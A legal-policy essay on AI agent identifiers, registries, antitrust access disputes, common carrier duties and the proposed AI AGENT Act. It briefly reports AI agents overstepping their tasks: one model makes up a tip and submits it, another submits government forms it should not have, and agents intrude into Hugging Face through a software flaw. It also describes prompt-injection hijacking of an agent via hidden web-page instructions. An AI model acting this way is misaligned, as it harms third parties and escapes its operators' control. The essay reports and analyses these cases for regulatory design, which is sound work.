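Both benefits require the website to look for identifiers and the agent to present one. A tip line has good reasons to accept anonymous messages from people, so an agent without an identifier would look like another anonymous person, especially if it presents itself as an ordinary browser, as some agents do. For incidents like this one, the law could require the runtime's operator to put its own identifier on outgoing requests. This duty would probably work well with a company like Anthropic, which is easy to find and had nothing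 to gain from hiding.

An identifier would not have stopped the model from making up the tip. Anthropic had told the model to perform tasks on web pages, so the model used no stolen credential and would have passed any identity check. A runtime rule against submitting forms on live websites would have prevented the incident more directly. Anthropic disclosed a separate case in which a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before doing so. An identifier could have helped with the cleanup there, because the agency could have searched for it and cancelled every form that carried it.

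The July intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a weaker case for identifiers. Investigators eventually traced the agents to OpenAI and would have done so sooner if the agents had presented identifiers, but an agent that gets in through a software flaw doesn't have to present one.

### Privacy, small developers, copies and thieves

The tasks people give an agent can reveal more about them than their web browsing does. Flanagan imagines someone who asks for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If the airline and other services all saw the same identifier, they could combine their records and learn all of this. Giving each service a different identifier makes this much harder, though the services could still match names and card numbers, and the registry could link the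 identifiers.

If every shop checks with the registry on every visit, the registry builds up a detailed record of the user's activity. It collects almost none of this information if it issues signed credentials that shops can check themselves, but a stolen credential then works until it expires.

Short credential lifetimes are a reasonable compromise. If credentials last ten minutes, a thief who steals one at a random moment can use it for five minutes on average, unless he has also stolen the secret key that renews it. An agent running all day would contact the registry 144 times, without revealing its destinations. A million such agents would make about 1,700 renewals a second, which is ordinary traffic for a large web service.

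None of this protects a whistleblower from a government that can get a court to open the record. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that reduced anonymity could hinder whistleblowing, and conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. For low-stakes actions such as sending a form, the law could accept a mark that names only the runtime's operator, which reveals little about any one of its millions of users. It could require identifiers that lead to a particular person only for actions such as making payments and opening accounts.

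For small developers, the main worry is the work and cost of registering. According to Alibaba Cloud's *My agents*, for example, a developer has to pass an identity check, control an internet domain, and register each agent through a website, because the service does not support real-time registration by software. A company can manage that, but a student with a free runtime may not own a domain, and a sub-agent that exists for four seconds could not register in time. Agents built on Google's own runtime enter its registry automatically, according to Google Cloud's *使用自动注册* ("Use automatic registration"), but agents hosted on unsupported runtimes need manual registration. If the law made registration compulsory, that difference would give developers one more reason to stay with a large platform.

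The burden would be lighter if the law registered people and companies instead of agents. A developer would prove her identity once, at little or no cost, and then issue identifiers to her own agents and keep a record of them. Capital or insurance requirements are harder to make affordable, and a flat requirement would drive out hobbyists at a level that would barely affect Google. The amount required should therefore grow with what an agent may spend, with none required below a low limit.

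Registering owners also makes copied agents easier to handle. Anyone can duplicate an agent in a moment. Hadfield and colleagues want an identity system to track agents that split, merge or copy themselves, whether they exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. That would be difficult, and a swarm may not contain a definite number of agents. China's standards assign each code to exactly one agent, so someone will have to define what counts as a single agent.

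*Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* describes an alternative from the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib that avoids counting agents. The scheme creates a legal unit with a secret cryptographic key, and whatever signs with that key acts for the unit. The baker's bank could work in much the same way. It needs to know only that a sub-agent holds a key for which the baker is responsible, not whether the sub-agent is "the same" agent as its parent. A dishonest owner could still make a copy of the agent without the key and use that copy for wrongdoing. The copy would be an unregistered agent, and others could protect themselves only by refusing to deal with it.

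A thief who steals the baker's key could make her answerable for his crimes. Chips that use a key without letting anyone copy it can reduce this risk. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes linked registries that anchor agents' identities in hardware, but it is one person's draft and the IETF has not endorsed it. The law also has to decide who pays for what the thief does, and American debit card rules are a usable model. A customer who reports a lost card within two business days of noticing bears at most $50 of the thief's spending, while one who waits longer may bear $500 or more. A similar rule would give the baker a reason to report the theft quickly, and making the identity provider bear any losses after her report would give it a reason to revoke the key quickly.

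Hijacking is a worse problem, because the attacker doesn't need the key. If hidden instructions on a web page take over the baker's agent, the agent will still present a genuine credential, and the bank could not detect the hijacking from it, even with an excellent registry. Phone companies can similarly confirm that a caller's number is genuine without learning whether the caller is honest.

The token's scope does limit the loss, in this case to $2,000. If the baker could also have listed her four suppliers' account numbers in the token, the bank would have refused the $700 payment to the swindler, whether the cause was a forged invoice or a hijacked agent. Identity providers might therefore prevent more harm by letting users grant permissions as specific as their instructions than by registering every agent.

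## When competition law makes a gatekeeper grant access

A narrowly written token helps the baker only if her bank will deal with her agent. A bank that offers its own agent has a commercial reason to refuse hers, and a legal duty to refuse unsafe agents would let it cite safety as its reason. A legislator who wants to create such a duty needs to know how freely gatekeepers can refuse agents today and when competition law requires them to grant access.

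### Amazon and the shopping agents

The leading American case concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through a user's account. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a line of identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute.

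Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in that case that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users willingly gave it their passwords. On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, because Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had allowed. The Ninth Circuit later suspended the order while it considered the appeal, according to Retail Insight Network.

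On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They considered the Assistant a tool, so they concluded that the user accessed Amazon's computers.

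The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals for using an agent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that they found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing, and that they considered another claimed harm, that the Assistant might not choose the best product, weak and abstract. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case on 18 August, according to Yona, and lost again on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

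The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They only predicted, on an early record, who would win under the two anti-hacking laws. A developer might still be liable if its agent contacts Amazon directly from the developer's servers or has more autonomy. Developers therefore have a legal reason to send requests through the user's own browser. This is awkward for a safety regulator because a shop can hardly tell such an agent from its user.

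Amazon can still sue on other grounds. The judges said in a footnote that their decision does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray lists breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property, here servers) as possible claims. Such claims can succeed even when a claim under the CFAA, the federal anti-hacking law, fails. In 2022 the data company hiQ won against LinkedIn on the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit, but the trial court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

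A contract claim against Perplexity is harder if only Amazon's customers agreed to the terms. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now take action against the users. Suing its shoppers would be terrible for business, but Amazon could threaten to suspend their accounts.

Amazon has since relied on its terms. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, and the next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself, appears to capture and store customers' credentials, and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's shopping pages (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, which stay in secure storage. It declined a request to remove Amazon from the service.

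The objection about credentials is a security concern, while the one about personalised pages is commercial. At present Amazon doesn't need to separate them, because the August ruling doesn't oblige it to admit any agent. That freedom is a problem for a safety regime that might require agents to carry identifiers, because an agent that identifies itself is easy to block. If the law required identifiers but let shops refuse any agent, honest developers would lose customers to developers who hid their agents' identity.

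### From railway bridges to heart-rate data

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the American law against monopolisation, generally lets even a monopolist choose whom it deals with. Courts have made exceptions for more than a century but have become much more reluctant to do so.

In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), a group of railways had bought the bridges, the ferry company and the terminal tracks at St Louis. About two dozen lines met there, and none could practically cross the Mississippi or enter the city without using the group's property. The Supreme Court found the arrangement unlawful but did not break it up. It ordered the owners to let any other railway join on just and reasonable terms, and to serve railways that stayed outside on terms as close as possible to the owners' own.

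*Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) concerned a single company, Otter Tail, that sold electricity in hundreds of towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some towns decided to run their own systems, it refused to sell them power wholesale or to carry power they bought elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that Otter Tail had used its control of the lines to keep its monopoly. The federal power regulator could order utilities to connect their systems but not to carry other suppliers' electricity, so the antitrust case provided a remedy that the regulator could not.

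The usual test comes from *MCI Communications v. AT&T* (1983). MCI sold long-distance services to businesses, and its calls could reach customers only over AT&T's local lines. AT&T refused some of the connections. The Seventh Circuit, an appeals court in Chicago, said that a rival claiming access to an essential facility must show four things:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
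3. The monopolist has denied the competitor its use.
4. Providing access is feasible.

The court upheld AT&T's liability for refusing the connections because AT&T had shown no legitimate business or technical reason for refusing them. It ordered a new trial on damages, which the jury had set at $600 million before the automatic tripling.

*Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985) added another route to liability. One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen and had long sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The larger company demanded a bigger share of the proceeds, then ended the arrangement and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against it. A company that turns down profitable sales probably expects to gain something else, and the jury could conclude that this one hoped to cripple its rival.

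The Supreme Court then narrowed the law sharply in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A 1996 statute required Verizon, which ran the local telephone network in New York, to share parts of it with competitors. Verizon filled their orders late, regulators penalised it, and a law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T, one of those competitors, sued under the Sherman Act. The Court rejected the claim, reasoning that companies may invest less in facilities they have to share, that judges are bad at setting prices and terms, and that forced negotiation between competitors can help them collude. The Court called *Aspen* a case at or near the outer boundary of liability, and it neither accepted nor rejected the essential facilities doctrine.

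The Court also distinguished *Otter Tail*, in which the defendant had refused some customers a service it already sold to others. Verizon's rivals wanted access to internal parts of its network, which it sold only under the statute. A connector company that serves fifty runtimes but refuses another looks more like the defendant in *Otter Tail*.

The most recent decision shows how hard these claims have become. AliveCor sold SmartRhythm, an Apple Watch feature that warned users of an irregular heartbeat. It relied on heart-rate figures that Apple calculated in the watch's exercise mode and shared with app developers. In 2018 Apple switched to a more accurate way of measuring heart rate during exercise, stopped sharing the old figures and introduced its own heartbeat feature. SmartRhythm no longer worked reliably, and AliveCor withdrew it in 2019. AliveCor's evidence included internal discussions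 in which Apple's staff recognised that changes to the old method could harm competitors' features.

AliveCor still lost. In *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (2026), Judge Friedland held for the Ninth Circuit that Apple's conduct was a refusal to deal, and that the old figures were not essential because Apple's own feature did not use them. It used a different set of readings, which Apple shared with everyone. AliveCor argued that those readings allowed only a worse product. Friedland answered that the doctrine does not entitle a competitor to whatever it needs to build a better product than the monopolist's.

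The rule mainly protects rivals from worse treatment than the gatekeeper gives itself. A gatekeeper that lets rival agents use the same tokens and data as its own agent can therefore withdraw any broader access fairly safely. Rivals may lose their case even with evidence that it knew the withdrawal would hurt them.

Courts are stricter when competitors act together. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a trade association tested gas appliances for safety and denied a new burner its seal of approval. Gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The maker alleged that the tests were not objective and that competing manufacturers had influenced them, and the Supreme Court let the case proceed. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused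 to consider whether competition itself was dangerous and said that argument belonged before Congress. Connector companies that shared a list of banned runtimes would face a greater antitrust risk than one company that kept its own list, at least if they or their allies sold competing agents.

### What changes when a regulator can order access

*Trinko* matters to anyone creating a safety regulator because the Court said that antitrust courts have less reason to step in where an agency has effective power to make a company share and to set the terms. Regulators had already responded to Verizon's delays in filling orders, and Verizon had paid $3 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to its competitors. A lawsuit would have added little protection and some risk of error.

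Suppose a statute lets a new agency order a connector company both to refuse unsafe runtimes and to admit safe ones at a fair price. If the maker of a rejected runtime sued, a court would probably send it to the agency. That is sensible if the agency is quick and competent, but a slow agency may leave the maker worse off than it would be without the statute, because the court will be less willing to help.

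If the agency can order a gatekeeper to refuse access but not to grant it, *Trinko*'s reason for courts to hold back no longer applies, and the rejected runtime's developer can sue. But its claim would be the kind that AliveCor lost, and the gatekeeper could argue that the safety law required the refusal. Courts sometimes give way to regulation altogether. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Supreme Court barred an antitrust suit against investment banks because it clashed with securities law.

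A clause preserving antitrust claims would help with that last risk but do little more. The 1996 telephone statute had such a clause, and the Court held in *Trinko* that it created no new claims. A statute that imposes a duty to refuse should therefore contain its own access rules, as the telephone statute did.

### Europe's easier test for open platforms

European competition law began almost as cautiously. Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, an Austrian newspaper with under 4% of daily circulation. Its much larger competitor, Mediaprint, ran the only nationwide early-morning home-delivery system for newspapers and refused to carry *Der Standard*. In *Bronner* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice said that such a refusal is unlawful only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company requesting access, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable to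 that company's business.

Bronner failed because newspapers could also reach readers by post or through shops and kiosks. He argued that his circulation was too small to support his own delivery system. The Court answered that he would have to show that a second system would be uneconomic even for a newspaper as large as Mediaprint's. An AI start-up would face the same difficulty if its best argument were that it couldn't afford to build what a large company could.

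The Court relaxed the test in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Enel X, part of an Italian energy group, had an app for finding and booking charging points for electric cars. Google refused to make the app work with Android Auto. Its first reason was that only media and messaging apps from other companies were eligible. It later cited security and the effort of creating a new template, the standard design that apps of one type must follow. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million.

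The judges held that an app developer need not prove a platform is indispensable if the dominant company built it for others to use as well as for itself. Android Auto was meant to carry other companies' apps, whereas Mediaprint had built its delivery system for its own newspapers. Refusing an app access to a platform like Android Auto can be unlawful if the platform would make the app more attractive to consumers, even if the app can survive without it.

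Google could still defend itself, because a dominant company may refuse access if it proves that access would compromise the platform's integrity or the security of its use, or is technically impossible for some other reason. If the only obstacle is that no template exists, the company must create one within a reasonable time, and may charge an appropriate price. A connector company in the same position couldn't refuse just because it had never supported travel agents. It would have to build that support unless it proved that access was unsafe or technically impossible.

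### WhatsApp and the rival assistants

On 15 October 2025, Meta changed the terms of the interface through which businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp. Under the new terms, companies whose main product was a general-purpose AI assistant would lose access on 15 January 2026, leaving Meta AI as the only such assistant on WhatsApp. On 24 December 2025, Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2025), ordered Meta to suspend the new terms.

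The European Commission moved more slowly. According to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*, the Commission opened its case on 4 December 2025 and sent formal objections on 9 February 2026. Meta let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee on 4 March, and the Commission objected again on 15 April. According to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the Commission concluded on 9 June that the fee was "in practice equivalent" to the ban. It gave Meta five working days to restore its pre-October terms, under which assistants paid nothing. Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of annual turnover if it disobeys.

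These are interim measures, which the Commission can impose during an investigation if it finds an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Commission had used this power only once before under the present rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019 (Houthoff, *A rare show of force*). The order lasts until June 2029 at the latest. Meta objects that the order lets some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

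The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, it rejected Meta's arguments that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The argument about technical pressures is the closest to a safety excuse. Meta had supported other companies' assistants before October and still ran its own, so it would have had to explain why only its rivals' messages were a strain.

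The order may not stay in force. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May, and no ruling had been reported by early December. When the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health in 2001, the court suspended them within months and the Commission eventually withdrew them, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*.

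Steptoe also thinks the main case will depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants. If it does, Meta has a good chance, because ChatGPT and the others have their own apps. But the Commission described the interface as infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties", which is close to the language of the Android Auto judgment. If the courts apply that judgment, rivals won't have to prove that WhatsApp is indispensable. Steptoe's stronger point is that Meta withdrew access it had already given, which is easier to condemn than a first refusal.

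The dispute over the fee shows a risk for a safety regime. A gatekeeper that is no longer allowed to refuse access outright can demand an expensive security audit instead. An audit that costs $200,000 a year would shut out a small runtime company that earns $150,000 a year, even if the audit's questions were sound.

### Two claims under the MCI test

Suppose one identity provider handles staff logins for 70% of large American employers and also sells an office agent. It stops issuing tokens to a rival's agents, on the grounds that the rival's runtime keeps poor logs.

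The rival can probably show market power. In a 1997 case against Kodak, the Ninth Circuit said that courts generally require a market share of about 65%. Whether the logins are essential is less clear, because the rival can still sell to the other 30% of employers. It would have to argue that employers who already use the provider form a separate market. The Ninth Circuit made that harder in *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023). It required proof, among other things, that customers could not easily have learned of the restriction and worked out its cost when they first bought the product. Large employers have lawyers and purchasing departments to do both. AliveCor's narrow market is a weak precedent, because Apple did not contest it on appeal.

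The rival has a stronger case on duplication. It could write a login service in a few months, but an employer with 20,000 staff accounts won't move them all to try one agent. Access also looks feasible, since the provider issued the same tokens last month. If poor logs are the real problem, the rival can offer to improve them.

The claim would probably fail on the third part, denial of access. The employer's administrators could create an ordinary staff account for the rival's agent and give the agent the password. That is slower and more awkward than using a token, but AliveCor's case suggests that inferior access still counts as access. It is also less safe, because an ordinary account usually has broader permissions than a token. American law could thus excuse the provider because this less safe route exists. If the provider blocked that route too while its own agent kept its tokens, the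 rival would have a much stronger case.

The rival might also rely on *Aspen*, because the provider ended a profitable arrangement. The rival's case would be stronger if it had offered the usual price and been refused. But the joint ski ticket in *Aspen* posed no security risk, while an identity provider can plausibly say it gave up the revenue to protect its customers. The rival would have to persuade a jury that this was a pretext.

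The second claim involves a connector that carries 60% of the airline bookings agents make. Its owner also runs a travel agent and refuses access to a competing one. This claim would almost certainly fail because the competitor could duplicate the connector. If the connector uses an open protocol, anyone can write another. Suppose a link to one airline costs $30,000 and 100 airlines account for most flights. Linking to all 100 would cost $3 million, which a serious competitor could afford even though a student couldn't. Airlines could also supply links themselves. The main exception would be an airline that had agreed to deal only through this connector, in which case the competitor might do better to challenge that exclusive contract.

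In Europe the same two claims would be stronger. Both companies built their services for others to use, so if the companies were dominant, the competitors wouldn't have to prove that the services were indispensable. European courts usually presume dominance at a market share of 50%, though the connector company could point to the open protocol as evidence that anyone can enter its market. The identity provider could still be liable if losing tokens made the rival's agent markedly less attractive, even if the agent could work through an ordinary staff account.

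The features that defeat the connector claim also make a connector a poor place to stop attackers, because if a competitor can build another, so can a criminal. But a competitor has to reach millions of customers who won't change their habits, while a criminal needs only one route that works. Rival assistants could reach people without WhatsApp, yet the Commission still found that losing access to it threatened serious harm to competition. A duty to refuse access can therefore effectively shut out rivals at a layer where it barely hinders attackers. A regulator should count the harm to competition against the duty, particularly where displacement is high.

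### Telling a safety reason from an excuse

A regulator can use these cases to judge refusals, even where an antitrust claim would fail. The most useful check is whether the gatekeeper meets its own requirements for access. If a connector company rejects a runtime for keeping logs for only 30 days, an inspector can look at how long the company's own agent keeps them. Equal treatment isn't quite enough, because a company can choose a standard that it meets and a newcomer can't, such as five years of operation without an incident.

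The regulator should also ask whether something short of refusal would remove the danger. Under the Android Auto judgment, a platform that lacks a template for an app should develop one instead of refusing access. Most of Amazon's stated security objections to Muse could also be remedied. Meta could make the agent identify itself, and Amazon could issue tokens with a spending limit so that customers never had to share a password. If Amazon still refused because Muse bypasses its personalised pages, its reason would be commercial. That might be a good reason for a shop to refuse, but it shouldn't count as a safety reason under the statute.

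The timing of a refusal is weaker evidence. Meta excluded other assistants while promoting its own, which looks bad, but a gatekeeper may discover a real flaw in the month it launches a competing product. A regulator could let the gatekeeper suspend an agent immediately in an emergency, then require it to produce its evidence within, say, ten days or restore access.

American and European law place the burden of proof on different companies. Under the MCI test, the excluded company must show that access is feasible, while under the Android Auto judgment, the dominant company must prove that access would be unsafe. The European rule suits a safety statute better, because the gatekeeper has the logs and knows why it refused. But a gatekeeper with a well-founded suspicion and little proof may have to admit a dangerous agent. The statute could make this less likely by accepting evidence of a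 specific risk, such as a failed test, before any harm occurs.

Antitrust courts are too slow to do this job. MCI sued in 1974 and won its appeal in 1983. AliveCor's feature stopped working reliably in 2018, and its case ended in January 2026. Even the Commission's emergency order came almost five months after Meta's ban took effect, a long time in a market where a product can rise as quickly as Codex did.

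These cases also cannot supply the safety duties. The law on refusals applies mainly to monopolists and dominant companies, so a small connector company can usually refuse access. The law also applies only when a company excludes someone. If a connector company admitted every runtime on equal terms, including those that check nothing, a court would have no ground to intervene under these decisions.

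## Common carrier rules and the AI AGENT Act

Antitrust law makes a company share its facilities only after someone has proved that it is powerful and has abused its power. Common carrier law imposes the duty in advance on every business of a certain kind, large or small. It is a better guide to combining access with safety, because some carriers have for decades had to accept dangerous cargo.

### What a carrier owes the public

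A common carrier, such as a railway, ferry or telephone company, offers to carry people, goods or messages for anyone who pays. The Communications Act of 1934, which governs American telephone companies, defines the term circularly, as anyone "engaged as a common carrier for hire". The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave a fuller test in 1976. Under that test, a common carrier presents itself as serving everyone alike, and its customers choose what to send. A company that decides case by case whom to deal with, and on what terms, does not qualify.

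Section 201 of the Communications Act requires a carrier to provide service on reasonable request and to keep its charges and practices just and reasonable. Section 202 forbids unjust or unreasonable discrimination between customers. Neither section requires identical treatment. A telephone company may disconnect a customer who doesn't pay and give a discount to one who makes thousands of calls, but it may not give a better line to a restaurant it owns than to the restaurant next door.

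### Chlorine by rail

Railroads have a similar duty to provide transport on reasonable request, and they have tried several times to exclude dangerous goods from it. Until 1978, they carried nuclear materials only under special contracts with individual shippers. Their regulator then ordered them to accept these materials as common carriers, according to a court opinion published by Justia.

In the clearest case, Union Pacific declined in 2009 to quote a price for carrying chlorine from US Magnesium, a Utah producer, on trips averaging 1,900 miles. Chlorine gas can kill people who breathe it. The route passed through two "High Threat Urban Areas" and several other large cities, according to the Surface Transportation Board (2009), which now regulates freight railroads. Buyers could have got chlorine from closer plants, so refusing might well have reduced the total risk.

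The Surface Transportation Board ruled that Union Pacific had to carry the hazardous material. The D.C. Circuit explained the reasoning in *James Riffin v. Surface Transportation Board* (2013): a railroad must transport hazardous materials "where the appropriate agencies have promulgated comprehensive safety regulations". The Department of Transportation and the Transportation Security Administration had done so, and a railroad that still refused would be substituting its own judgment about safety for theirs. Watson's *Shippers Oppose Petition By Union Pacific Seeking STB Permission to Decline Hazmat* reports that both agencies had sided with the shippers and that Union Pacific's only outside support came from another railroad, CSX.

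A railroad that can't refuse a cargo may try to deter the shipper by charging high rates. In 2010 the Surface Transportation Board found that Union Pacific's rates for carrying US Magnesium's chlorine to two towns in Arizona were unreasonably high, and allowed US Magnesium to recover up to $1 million over five years.

In the *Riffin* case, two men applied to run about 800 feet of track in New Jersey on condition that they would not have to carry cargo that is toxic to inhale. They said the insurance would cost too much. The Board took the view that hardship does not excuse a carrier from its duty. It rejected the application, and the court agreed, because letting new carriers choose their own exclusions would leave gaps in the national network.

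Railroads still resent the arrangement. The Association of American Railroads' *Why Do Freight Railroads Transport Hazmat?* complains that railroads bear high risks but have limited control over the shipments, the tank cars or the routes, and that current regulations underprice those risks. A shop that had to admit other companies' AI agents could make a similar complaint.

The railroad rule depends on two conditions that AI agents don't meet: someone other than the carrier sets comprehensive safety rules, and the cargo doesn't change after inspection. Without outside safety rules, a gatekeeper would have to admit agents that nobody had judged safe. And because an agent that passes a test may later take instructions from a malicious web page, rules for agents would have to allow quick suspension as well as checks on entry.

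### Could a connector be a carrier?

Connectors fit the D.C. Circuit's 1976 test for common carriers better than any other layer an agent passes through. A company that links any paying runtime operator to hundreds of services on standard terms is offering its service to everyone, and the operators choose what to send. An airline's connector to its own booking system is different because the airline is only selling its own tickets.

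Identity providers mostly accept any developer who agrees to their terms, but they judge who someone is, which has little to do with carrying messages. Runtimes fit the common carrier model worst, because a hosted runtime chooses which tools to offer and adds its own instructions to the user's. A duty to carry whatever users sent would also conflict with any duty to check tool calls.

Even connectors would probably not meet the Communications Act's definition of a common carrier. Since 1996, the Act has treated a company as a common carrier only to the extent that it offers telecommunications, which means moving information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. A connector changes the form of each request so that the airline's computers will accept it.

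In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, made the definition even harder to meet. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had classed broadband companies as carriers so that it could impose net neutrality rules, which stop them from blocking or slowing lawful websites. The court held that broadband is an "information service", because it lets users retrieve, store and use information, and that the FCC therefore had no power to impose the rules. If a company that mainly moves data isn't a carrier under this Act, a connector company almost certainly isn't one either.

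The judges gave the FCC's reading of the law no special weight because the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) had ended deference to agencies' readings of statutes. *Riffin* relied on that deference. It remains a precedent for railroads, but an agency that claimed an old, general statute created a duty to carry AI agents would now have to persuade judges that its reading was the best one. Congress would probably have to write a new law to create that duty.

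Congress could borrow an exception from the net neutrality rules. They let a broadband company interfere with traffic for "reasonable network management", which meant a mainly technical purpose, such as security or relieving congestion, and a measure suited to it. In 2008 the FCC applied an early version of this idea to Comcast, which had been secretly interrupting uploads by people who used the file-sharing program BitTorrent. Comcast said it was managing congestion. But it had interrupted uploads when the network wasn't busy, and had affected customers who used little capacity. (A court overturned the order in 2010 because the FCC lacked the authority to issue it.)

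An inspector could use the same comparison on a connector company that claimed to be limiting heavy traffic but slowed only its rivals' agents. The comparison works less well when the company gives safety as its reason. Congestion is easy to measure, but whether an agent's repeated logins are an attack or an authorised security test often depends on facts the company doesn't have.

Carrier duties can also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. In 2021 Texas passed a law that described the largest social media platforms as common carriers and barred those with more than 50 million American users from removing posts because of their viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to this law and one from Florida back to the lower courts. A majority also said that choosing and arranging posts for a feed is expressive, and that Texas could not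 interfere merely because it wanted a different balance of opinion. The Court suggested that delivering direct messages might be different.

By that reasoning, Congress could probably require an identity provider to issue a token, or require a connector company to pass on a booking, because neither action expresses a view. A law requiring a social network to display whatever users' agents write would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

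### What the AI AGENT Act would require

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a law that would impose many of the duties of a common carrier without using that label. He published a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. The Senate referred it to its commerce committee the same day, according to the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), and the committee does not appear to have acted on it since. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Warner would have to introduce it again.

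The June draft, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would let people appoint an agent to shop, post and change settings for them on any large online platform, with the same access they have. A platform is large if it has had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The draft would cover consumer-facing businesses, including shops, social networks, personal finance companies and AI services, so the duty to serve would fall mostly on the shop or bank at the end of the chain. The draft would not cover a connector company that sold only to other businesses, or a bank with two million customers.

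The conditions of access resemble sections 201 and 202. Platforms must admit agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. They may limit heavy use or charge for it, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes heavy use with the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. A platform with its own agent must offer rivals a functionally equivalent interface.

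In return, whoever offers or operates an agent must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). This will usually be the company that operates the runtime, but the draft also covers people who run agents for themselves. Warner's commentary says registration would keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, such as the app that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used to harvest Facebook users' data. A company may be able to register by attesting that it complies, and the FTC or an approved certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft seems to let an agent start work before anyone has evaluated it.

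Agents owe their users fiduciary duties, like those of a lawyer or trustee. They must follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, act with ordinary prudence, and avoid benefiting themselves at the user's expense. They may not use personal data for advertising. They must keep records in real time, and may not hand their authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. No contract can waive these duties. The bakery owner's agent would have needed her permission before it passed an invoice to an outside company's sub-agent.

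Independent certifiers may vet agents against standards at least as strict as these duties, and the law would presume that a certified agent complies unless someone proves otherwise. No certifier may get most of its revenue from any single agent company or platform. A certifier whose only clients were three agent companies, each providing a third of its revenue, would satisfy that rule but still have good reason to please all three.

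Platforms must also set whatever privacy and security standards for agents are reasonably necessary to address a threat to the platform or its users' data, and file them with the FTC for publication. A platform that rejects an agent under these standards must report its reasons to the FTC and to the agent's provider. The provider has 14 days (a provisional figure) to fix the problem and may appeal to the FTC. The platform may keep the agent out until the provider shows that it meets the standards.

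The draft requires platforms to serve agents and sets safety conditions on their access, but it places no real duty on platforms to refuse them. A platform *may* turn away an unregistered agent, or one that repeatedly facilitates fraud, but does not have to.

The safety conditions mostly protect the agent's user. An agent that bought forty concert tickets for resale at its user's request would breach none of its fiduciary duties, and the user could tell it to delete the records. For harm that agents do to businesses and the government, the draft relies largely on a working group to develop proposals. Warner introduced a separate bill the same day, the Secure AI Development Act, which would require secure testing of the most advanced models before deployment, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026).

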